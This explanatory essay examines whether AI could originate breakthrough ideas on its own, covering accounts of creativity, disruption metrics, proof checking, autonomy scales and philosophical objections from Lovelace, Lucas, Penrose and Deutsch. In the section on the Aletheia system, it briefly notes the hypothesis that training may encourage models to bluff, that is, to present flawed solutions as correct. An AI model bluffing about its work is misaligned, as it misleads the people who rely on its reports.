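# Could AI Have Breakthrough Ideas on Its Own? The Arguments for a Plateau and for a Sudden Arrival

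## What the question asks, and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, prove theorems and suggest experiments. Researchers disagree about whether these systems could also produce a breakthrough idea in science or engineering without a human providing the insight, and about whether progress in AI will stall before they can. Most of the argument is about language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and produce text in reply, and about the research systems that companies and universities build around them.

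Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, notes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people remember as the birth of AI, named creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. She also mentions a program from the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip won a patent, which requires an invention that would not be obvious to a person skilled in the art. Later, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics called Adam formed hypotheses, ran experiments on them and revised its conclusions. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King, whose group built Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in that way. Few people therefore deny that a machine can find something new. They disagree about what kind of new thing it can find and how much of the discovery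 is the machine's own.

People who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about whether an AI had a breakthrough idea, and much of that disagreement is about what the words mean. In November 2026 two independent groups confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had produced with its model Claude. James Maynard of Oxford still thought it too early to say how much of the proof was deep theory-building and how much was existing technique, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* had predicted roughly this situation. It said that some experts would call the machines' work groundbreaking, others would call it obvious, and it would be hard to say afterwards how much credit a model deserved.

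### What makes an idea a breakthrough

Boden defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and she distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody has ever had it before. A schoolchild who works out unaided why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had an idea that is only P-creative. The distinction is awkward to apply to language models, because an idea that looks new may already be in the text the model learned from.

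She then names three ways of arriving at an idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking, and finds out what its rules allow. She thinks even original scientists mostly do this. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which allows ideas the old rules excluded. In her example, chemists could not conceive of benzene as a ring while they assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. August Kekulé proposed that the string closes into a ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

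Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Some theorists argue that there is no border, because transformation is itself exploration, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that only transformation changes the starting rules.

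She also doesn't think changing rules is the hard part for a computer. In an essay for the philosophy and ideas website IAI, she points to evolutionary programs, which make random changes to their own rules and, in some cases, keep the variants that come closest to what the task requires. Often a person has to select the variants, because nobody can write down what makes a result worth keeping. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden (1998) had already predicted that AI would generate new ideas more easily than it would evaluate them.

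Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, studied whole fields rather than individual thinkers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called ordinary research "normal science". Researchers share a paradigm, meaning a body of theory, methods and model solutions, and spend their careers on the puzzles that arise within it. Results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, researchers lose confidence in it, and in a scientific revolution the field adopts a different paradigm, with different questions and a different standard for a good answer.

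Special relativity is the standard example of a breakthrough, but Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that no experiment available in 1905 could have singled it out. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the ether, the medium that physicists supposed light to travel through, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether in his theory by proposing that objects shrink in the direction of their motion, while Einstein dropped it. At first the two theories explained the known measurements about equally well. Einstein's won because it led to further discoveries, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Breakthrough ideas can also arrive incomplete and with errors, so correctness is a poor test for them. Darwin, for example, later attached a mistaken theory of heredity to natural selection, and the core idea survived.

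The third account replaces judgement with counting. Sociologists of science use a disruption index, often called the CD index, which compares the later papers that cite a work with the later papers that cite the work's own sources:

D = (papers citing only the work − papers citing both the work and its sources) / (all papers citing either)

Suppose that 100 later papers cite an article, at least one of its sources, or both. Sixty cite only the article, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the sources. Then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that later researchers no longer needed the earlier work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) give two Nobel-winning papers as examples in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 because it displaced rival models. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which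 used established theorems to build a method for calculating electronic structure, scores −0.22 because researchers who cited it also kept citing the theorems.

The measure has known faults. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that this growth, along with habits such as self-citation, distorts the score. If 20 of the 60 papers in the example had added one courtesy citation to an older source, the counts would be 40, 40 and 20, and D would fall from 0.4 to zero even though the article itself was the same. Park and colleagues corrected for longer reference lists in several ways and still found that the average paper had become less disruptive since 1945.

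At the other end of the scale, a work with no references scores a perfect 1 as soon as anybody cites it. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the decline is real, against critics who attribute it to such works, while *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) leaves them out. Researchers normally compute the index over the five years after publication, so an AI result published in autumn 2026 will have no score until autumn 2031.

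The accounts disagree on real cases. Harvey's pump is a combination, which needs no change of rules, yet it changed physiology. Kekulé's ring is a transformation for Boden, but a follower of Kuhn might well call it normal science, since chemists kept their atoms, bonds and valences. Walter Kohn won a Nobel Prize for work that scores as consolidating on the index. Working scientists do not seem to mind the overlap. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. Tao valued either one, though in Boden's terms the new mathematics would be a transformation and the new connection a combination.

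It therefore makes sense to define a breakthrough idea by its effect: it changes how a field works or opens a line of work that was closed. An incremental result is correct and new, but its author reached it with concepts and methods the field already had. By this definition, a machine that could only combine existing ideas might still produce a breakthrough, and a machine could alter its own rules without producing one.

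RAND's commentary adds a criterion that is especially useful for machine-made results. A new conceptual idea is one that, once somebody puts it into words, makes a listener say "I get it now" and lets that listener build on it. Natural selection, curved spacetime and the benzene ring all meet this criterion. The commentary classes AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that earned its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as an enormous computational success instead. Hindustan Times illustrates the same contrast with a pocket calculator, which could not subtract three from two until somebody had developed the concept of negative numbers. The weakness of the criterion is that a deep idea inside an unreadable proof fails it until someone explains the idea clearly, which may take years.

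### How the systems learn, and how anyone checks them

A language model gets its general knowledge from pretraining. Engineers cut a very large body of text into short pieces, feed the model a passage, and have it assign a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the piece that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that piece slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and habits of argument. Much of the scepticism about machine originality starts from the fact that it learned all of this by predicting text that people had already written.

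Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody needs to have written down the right answer, so the model can in principle find solutions that appeared in no text. But the method needs a score, and for many scientific questions nobody knows how to supply one quickly.

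An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search or a code interpreter, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics called Aletheia. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier looks for flaws, and a Reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves or the attempts run out. All three parts use a Gemini model, but separating them still helps because the model finds flaws in a finished text that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that training may encourage bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make its conclusion seem better supported than it is.

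Broadly, a verifier is any procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right. Aletheia's verifier is a language model, and it makes mistakes. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and a little over 82% of those solutions were correct, so the verifier accepted some wrong answers. A laboratory experiment is also a verifier, but it is slow. The strictest verifiers exist only in mathematics and parts of computing.

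Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, is the best-known tool of that strict kind. A user writes a claim at the top of a file, such as "there is no largest prime number", and below it the argument, in steps small enough for a computer to check. The checking program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic, or something already proved in the file. If one step fails, the whole proof fails. Length is no obstacle, and the Riemann proof of November 2026 ran to 17 million lines.

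Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim in the file, but not that this claim matches the famous problem, a limit that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. If someone defined "prime" wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the author left no step unfinished and added no extra assumption.

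Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish how significant the result is. Feng and colleagues point out that an outsider who knows a solution is correct may still be unable to tell whether it is a major advance or trivial. They propose that experts grade significance separately, from 0 for negligible novelty, through 2 for publishable research, to 4 for a landmark of generational importance, with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a possible example of a 4. This scale still grades the result rather than the ideas used to reach it. An important theorem may rest on familiar ideas, and a new idea may first appear in the proof of something minor.

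### What "on its own" covers

Research involves at least five jobs: choosing the problem, framing it, proposing an idea, testing the idea, and recognising its worth. Framing means deciding how to describe the problem and what would count as an answer. Autonomy is the share of this work that a machine does without human help. Using a single label for the whole process tends to hide which jobs people helped with.

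Suppose a laboratory wants batteries that work in deep cold, and its director asks an AI agent to find an additive that keeps the liquid inside the cell from thickening. The agent goes through old records and finds that cells fail at the same rate whether the liquid is thick or thin, so it looks at the surface of the electrode instead. It proposes that the cells fail because a film forms there in the cold, and that a certain salt would prevent the film. Technicians mix the salt and load the cells, and a robotic bench runs the trials the agent designed. The film is ninth in a report of forty findings. A chemist reads the report and realises that the film also explains failures in three other kinds of battery.

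| Job | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The director wanted batteries for deep cold | Human |
| Framing it | The agent dropped the question of thickness and turned to the electrode | Machine |
| Proposing the idea | The agent suggested the film, and the salt against it | Machine |
| Testing it | The agent designed the trials and the bench ran them; technicians prepared the cells | Mostly machine |
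| Recognising its worth | The chemist picked one finding out of forty | Human |

Suppose an AI produces a list of forty findings, one of which explains why batteries fail in the cold. A press office could truthfully announce that AI had discovered the cause. A sceptic could reply, just as truthfully, that the list is not a discovery until somebody knows which finding matters.

Published scales of autonomy would not settle the argument, because they weigh the jobs differently. Feng and colleagues call a mathematical result "essentially autonomous" if AI generated the core content without essential human intervention, and they give that grade to one of their own papers even though people posed its questions. The battery finding would probably also qualify. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also considers who has the authority to validate the work and who is responsible for it. It keeps a system at the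 level "human-verified, AI-executed" as long as people must still judge validity and novelty, so the chemist's role would put the battery agent at that level.

King's ladder runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 3, a system runs experiments on a question that people have fixed. At level 4, it formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain. The battery agent falls somewhere between the two because it ran the trials and also rewrote the question. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, even at the highest level a person provides the initial idea or well-posed question, and a person decides what deserves publication.

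Grading job by job avoids most of this, and some developers have begun doing something similar. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model for mathematics and search, rates the use of AI in the model's own development task by task on a five-level scale. It puts running experiments and deploying the model at level 4, where AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set. It puts designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify. The ratings are only the core contributors' informed opinion, but these contributors saw the least autonomy in the work closest to having a new idea.

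Who chose the problem may matter little in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof is no less admired because Fermat posed the problem three centuries earlier. The choice can matter a great deal in the scientific revolutions Kuhn described, because the insight is often seeing that the field has been asking the wrong question. The requirement that no human supply the insight therefore applies mainly to framing, proposing and recognising. It applies to choosing the problem only when that choice already contains the idea.

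It is not obvious whose standard applies when judging an idea's worth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes hypothetical systems that pursue whatever they rate as interesting and build up a separate "AI mathematics" that people may find dull or already know. Such a system would be highly autonomous but might never change a human field. As of April 2026, some months before the autumn results, the paper found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own outside tightly constrained searches. It also noted that a sceptic could attribute every joint discovery to humans using a tool.

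Autonomy and importance are separate scales. King notes that a system at level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 may produce trivial or incorrect work. The disputed question is whether AI can make important discoveries autonomously. A minor theorem proved with full autonomy is only indirect evidence that it can, as is a great discovery made with heavy human steering, because each is high on only one scale.

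### Two things that people call a plateau

People who forecast a plateau may mean either a halt or a ceiling. The two are easily confused, but someone can believe in one without the other. A halt means that AI ability levels off. A ceiling means that ability keeps rising, with more theorems proved and better predictions each year, but never produces a breakthrough idea.

A flat performance curve is weak evidence that progress has halted. When Feng and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Think model more and more computing per problem on a test of 30 olympiad-style problems, its accuracy rose a long way and then levelled off. But by January 2026 a newer version of the model needed about a hundredth of the computing for the same performance, and Aletheia did better still with similar amounts. Curves also flatten when scores approach the maximum, as they have on this test, where Aletheia scored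 95% using a model from February 2026. To show a lasting halt, scores would have to stay flat on many tests where they could still rise, through several generations of models.

A ceiling might not show up in such scores, because most tests have an answer key and so contain only questions that somebody has already answered. Djajadikerta calls science under a ceiling "hypernormal science", in which prediction within current theories keeps improving while the capacity to ask new kinds of question weakens. His thought experiment concerns animal breeders, who for centuries recorded which animals they mated and how the offspring turned out. A model that learned from those records could predict the size or yield of the next generation very well, but it would never arrive at the gene as a unit of inheritance, or at DNA as its carrier. Farmers with excellent forecasts would have no reason to notice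 anything missing. The thought experiment illustrates a ceiling but cannot show whether present systems are under one.

The two claims also fail in different ways. A halt can end with the next model. One accepted counterexample would refute a ceiling, meaning the claim that breakthrough ideas will never come. No run of failures can prove that claim, because the years before a late breakthrough would look the same. Its defenders therefore need an argument as well as a record of failures. Some argue from how present systems learn or from the difficulty of checking new ideas, and others hold that no machine could originate an idea at all.

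## Arguments that no machine can originate an idea

The oldest of these arguments dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned her caution about one machine into an argument about all of them:

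1. A machine does only what its instructions order it to do.
2. People write the instructions, and they can order only what they already know how to do.
3. So any idea in a machine's output came from people.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "know how to do", because a person can know a procedure without knowing what it will produce. Lovelace was aware of this, and pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked through, provided someone knew the series of operations. She also imagined people inventing laws at will and letting the engine deduce results they would never have thought to look for, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

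Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers, replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had predicted their behaviour in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought people who found this impossible were assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. This reply only partly succeeds, because a wiring fault can also surprise an engineer, and nobody would call the fault an idea. His other remark is harder to answer. He asked who could be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from what a teacher had planted, or from following well-known principles. A test that disqualifies machines because their ideas have earlier sources would disqualify people too.

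Turing's reply about learning contradicts the claim that people must know how to do whatever they order a machine to do. He estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write out an adult mind by hand, so he suggested writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it. The programmer fixes the rules by which the machine learns, and the machine's experience then changes the rules by which it acts. He predicted that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This fairly describes language models, whose engineers write the training procedure but do not choose the weights.

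The objection therefore holds for a program whose author worked out every step, but it does not rule out original ideas from a machine that learns. For other programs, how much credit the machine deserves depends on how much of an idea was already in the training text or the user's request. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that machines would have ideas, and that he had mainly pointed out fallacies in the opposing arguments.

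### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more technical argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

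The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, used the theorem as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so the arithmetic it can produce matches the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's sentence G as a truth.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

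Adding G to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence. A routine that keeps adding such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the routine is itself a rule, and the system that includes it still has an unprovable sentence. Turing had already objected that a person can outdo one machine at a time but not all machines at once. Lucas answered that he only needs to find one failure in whichever machine his opponent proposes.

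Most critics attack the claim that a human can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To go further than the machine, a person must know that the system is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If human reasoning is such a system, it cannot prove its own consistency either.

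The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw once they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He later added that we may have to assume our own consistency to think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that having to assume something doesn't make it true. Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, objected that the formal system behind a human mind might be so complicated that no human could write out its sentence G. People would then be machines that don't understand their own program well enough to use Lucas's argument on themselves.

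The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and the second, from 1994, contains a version that tries to derive a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
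4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. On the supposition, though, F′ can prove whatever I can. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the argument is most vulnerable where Penrose claims to know that his own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians are sometimes wrong about whether their reasoning is sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed the error until 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott uses this case against Penrose. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott finds that term too vague to support the argument.

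These arguments also assume an idealised mathematician who never dies and can follow a formal system of any size. Everything an actual person says in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could in principle reproduce it. Lucas answers that he is interested in what a person could do, not in what the person happens to do before dying. That is reasonable, but it means the argument no longer describes any mathematician who has lived. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not show the mind to be more than a machine, and he attributes the same view to Gödel. In 1951 Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

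Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that no machine can be a full copy of a mind. It would not rule out a machine having an important idea. Lucas accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. He denies only that one machine could simulate all of it, and he concedes that the question the machine cannot answer is a "niggling" one. A machine could propose a new theory of gravity and still be unable to prove its own sentence G.

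Lucas also discusses what would happen if a machine began to have ideas of its own. Turing had compared minds to a nuclear pile. In most minds, an idea from outside sets off, on average, less than one further idea, and the activity dies away, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be like those few. Lucas thought a very complex machine might start to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed, but he wrote that it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". By a machine he meant something whose behaviour follows from its parts and their initial state, apart from any random choices among fixed options.

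Under a definition like this, "no machine can originate an idea" becomes untestable if people treat a device's original idea as evidence that the device is not a machine, because nothing could then count as a counterexample. The claim also stops predicting anything, since a laboratory that owned such a device would have its ideas whether or not the device was called a machine. One way to find out whether someone is making this kind of claim is to ask, before the next result comes out, what result would change their mind.

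### Deutsch on guessing explanations

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, takes a different position: machines could create new knowledge, but training them to meet an objective is not how to get there. David Deutsch is a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, and he takes his account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. His argument runs roughly like this:

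1. New explanations come from conjecture, which means guessing, and from criticism, which removes bad guesses. Evidence can test a guess but does not supply it.
2. A thinker must be free to consider any idea, including new goals, because goals are also guesses that a thinker revises along the way.
3. Training a program to meet a testable objective works by narrowing what the program considers.
4. So this method will not produce a program that creates explanations.

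Deutsch argues that human brains and artificial minds could think the same things. He holds that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.

Special relativity gives Deutsch's account of conjecture some support, since the measurements available in 1905 could not decide between Einstein and Lorentz. A forum reply, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, objects that information can only be inborn or come from past experience. That may be true of a theory's ingredients, but someone still has to propose a theory that goes beyond them, which is the step Deutsch describes.

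His claim about training is more doubtful. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to promising moves, whereas a real thinker could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent another game. But chess has fixed rules as well as a fixed goal, and a fixed goal alone doesn't necessarily restrict the ideas used to reach it. When engineers use reinforcement learning on mathematical proofs, the score can depend only on whether the finished proof is correct, and the system may then introduce any concept that helps it get there.

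Deutsch's account of human evolution also makes his conclusion harder to defend. He argues that creativity evolved because it helped people preserve their culture by imitating their elders, not because innovation was useful, since almost nobody innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. If he is right, a process that favoured faithful copying produced minds that could later invent physics, and he needs a further reason why training on human text could not do something similar. His reason is that people imitate by guessing what the other person is trying to achieve, and in his view no AI of 2019 could imitate complex new behaviour that way. His theory of knowledge doesn't settle whether later systems can, so that question has to be answered with evidence.

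Deutsch's argument is stronger when the breakthrough requires changing the goal. A system trained to make better predictions gets no reward for deciding that the field is predicting the wrong quantity. Even then, Deutsch rules out only one method of building machines, and he expects that another would succeed.

It is less clear what evidence he would accept against his view. Deutsch and Siskin's summary of one of his talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think and create explanations as people do. In Naval's interview *Deutsch Files III*, he says that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. He also expects that testing a program while building it could be counterproductive. His claim about explanations can still be tested. If a trained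 system proposed a new explanation that survived expert criticism, that would count against him. A defender could reject this evidence only by saying that the result wasn't really an explanation because a trained system had produced it, which would repeat Lucas's move with a different word.

### Bodies, curiosity and caring about the answer

Other sceptics start from something that human discoverers have and machines seem to lack. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, emphasises the physical world. AI needs to understand "the world of atoms" and not only bits and logic, he says in an interview that Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes. The argument from embodiment can be written as follows:

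1. Scientists reach some new concepts by picturing how physical things would behave, as Einstein did when he imagined riding a train at close to the speed of light.
2. Nobody can do this well without having learned, through the senses or through action, how the physical world behaves.
3. Systems trained on text have not learned this.
4. So they cannot reach such concepts.

Turing had a partial answer to the idea that learning needs particular senses. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could still touch and move, so her case shows that people can learn without sight or hearing, not that learning is possible without a body.

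Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, reports on a benchmark of physical intuition, with 522 questions about what pictures and short videos imply without showing it directly, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. In October 2026 people scored 93.1 and the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. This large gap supports the claim that these systems lack something people learn by living in the world. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead emphasizes how well language models now do on tasks that many people thought would need a quite different kind of system. The scores are only indirect evidence about scientific ideas, because the questions are about everyday scenes.

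Hassabis describes imagination as a type of simulation. He thinks that training on images, video and sound may supply what text leaves out, so he doesn't conclude that a machine must have a body. On that view, the argument applies only until engineers train systems on much more than text. It also barely applies to fields such as number theory, where physical intuition plays a smaller part.

The sceptic's argument from curiosity is that a machine will never find the question that opens a new field, because it pursues the goals it is given, while people notice that something is odd and pursue it. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis thinks the ability to formulate the right questions and hypotheses separates great scientists from good ones.

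Curiosity can mean a feeling or a tendency to investigate whatever one cannot yet predict. Engineers can build the tendency. Researchers have trained game-playing programs with a reward for reaching situations that the program predicts badly, and such programs do explore without any other goal. A well-known weakness is that they can get stuck watching a screen of random noise indefinitely, because it never becomes predictable. So a machine can have a tendency to explore and still lack the judgement to tell a deep puzzle from a meaningless one. This is a serious problem for present methods, and giving the machine more curiosity wouldn't solve it.

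One argument is that real insight requires caring whether the answer is true. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made a similar demand in 1949, when he said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that anyone else thinks is to be that person, a standard of proof we don't apply to each other.

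One version of the argument that creativity requires feeling makes a causal claim, which can be tested. Caring keeps a scientist working on a problem for years, so a machine that doesn't care might give up too soon or settle for a poor answer. If caring does nothing else, another source of persistence could replace it. In the version that Jefferson's demand suggests, feeling is part of what "creative" means. A machine without feelings could then produce Einstein's theory word for word, and the sceptic would still refuse to call it creative. That refusal may matter a great deal for deciding whom to admire, but it doesn't limit what the machine can produce.

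Hassabis's own standard is demanding, but it doesn't depend on what the machine feels. According to a transcript quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he asked in January 2026 for a new theory of physics comparable to general relativity or a new genre of art, and said that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it. Anyone can check whether a machine has produced such a theory. He expected a system that could do all this, and match human physical skills as well, in five to ten years.

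### If human insight is trial and error

All these arguments compare machines with the human ability to originate ideas, so it matters how that ability works. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought resembles natural selection. In the process he called blind variation and selective retention, something produces variations, a reasonably stable standard selects among them, and memory keeps the ones that pass. "Blind" means that the thinker produces a variation without knowing beforehand whether it will work, not that every variation is equally likely.

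Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studied the careers of eminent scientists and artists, developed the theory further. He found that people tend to produce their best work in the periods when they produce the most work, and that the ratio of successes to attempts changes little over a career. One would expect this pattern if even great scientists cannot tell which of their ideas will succeed. Simonton later put the connection between blindness and creativity into a formula:

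c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here c is the creativity of an idea, p is the probability that the person would have produced it straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A standard solution with p = 0.9, u = 0.9 and v = 0.9 scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. An equally useful idea that was unlikely and untested, with p = 0.1 and v = 0.2, scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a real discovery.

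Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg reply that experts do not guess blindly, because their knowledge of the subject steers them towards promising ideas. They add, as Deutsch does, that the space of possible ideas is far too large for unguided search. Campbell's defenders can accept much of this, because past selection may have taught experts where to look, while the last step beyond what is known remains a guess. This reply makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, since almost any discovery involves some guidance and some guessing.

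If Campbell and Simonton are broadly right, originating an idea requires nothing that only people could have. A machine that produces variations, selects among them and keeps the results would be doing what people do. Turing suggested something close to this in 1950, when he compared changes to his child machine with mutations and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that would fix it. He also recommended giving a learning machine a random element, which is useful when a problem has many acceptable solutions and nobody knows where they are.

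The theory would also explain why producing a million ideas is not enough. A language model can generate variations far faster than any person, but if they all lie close to what people have already written, there is nothing new to select. If they do include a breakthrough, something must still recognise it among the failures, and Boden expected this to be the harder task for machines. If Sternberg is right instead, and knowledge is the main guide to new ideas, that does not rule out machines either, because they can acquire knowledge too.

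## Arguments that learning from past text sets a ceiling

If discovery needs many varied guesses, as Campbell proposed, the text a language model learned from may limit the guesses it can make. Many sceptics conclude that it can fill gaps between things it has seen (interpolate) but cannot go beyond them (extrapolate). Unlike the arguments from Lovelace and Gödel, this one concerns a particular way of building machines, and experiments can test parts of it.

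### Combining ideas and replacing them

In the early 2020s many people expected AI to speed up science by searching through combinations of existing knowledge. They drew on recombinant growth, an economic theory that innovation comes from putting old ideas together in new ways. *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024) argues that breakthroughs come from replacing ideas rather than combining them. Two things that do the same job are rivals, so nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb. An inventor can combine things that do different jobs, but the result is seldom better than either of them. A microwave oven with a built-in television is original, but it would not replace ordinary ovens or televisions.

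They supported this with the disruption index. They took the disruptive articles from nearly 35 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2010 and paired them with their most influential sources. In 48% of the pairs, both works belonged to the same research field, 24 times the share expected from random pairing. Articles that cited fields further apart from each other were less disruptive on average, in every discipline and period and for every team size. Across 3,382 pairs of early and later versions of the same paper, widening the range of fields also went with a lower disruption score.

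The evidence concerns human papers and averages. Harvey's description of the heart as a pump was a breakthrough that did combine distant subjects. A replacement can also be a combination. The light bulb that displaced the candle joined a glowing filament to a vacuum and an electricity supply. A conclusion about AI also assumes that a model can only combine, which Li and colleagues did not test. They ended by asking whether AI would have the motivation and the ability to challenge past science. Since then, developers have built systems whose whole task is to beat the best known solution, with a checker to confirm it, which is roughly the kind of competition Li and colleagues described.

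### The "Novelty Horizon"

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, tried in November 2026 to establish the missing premise. They define a horizon beyond which a language model cannot reliably perform a task. A task lies beyond it if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The answer falls outside the convex hull of the training examples.
2. The task needs reasoning about causes that the correlations in the training text do not contain.
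3. The task concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training text ends.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. With training examples at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside it, because weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 produce it. No weights produce (3, 3), so it lies outside. According to the horizon argument, a model can generate something like (1, 1) but has no basis for generating something like (3, 3).

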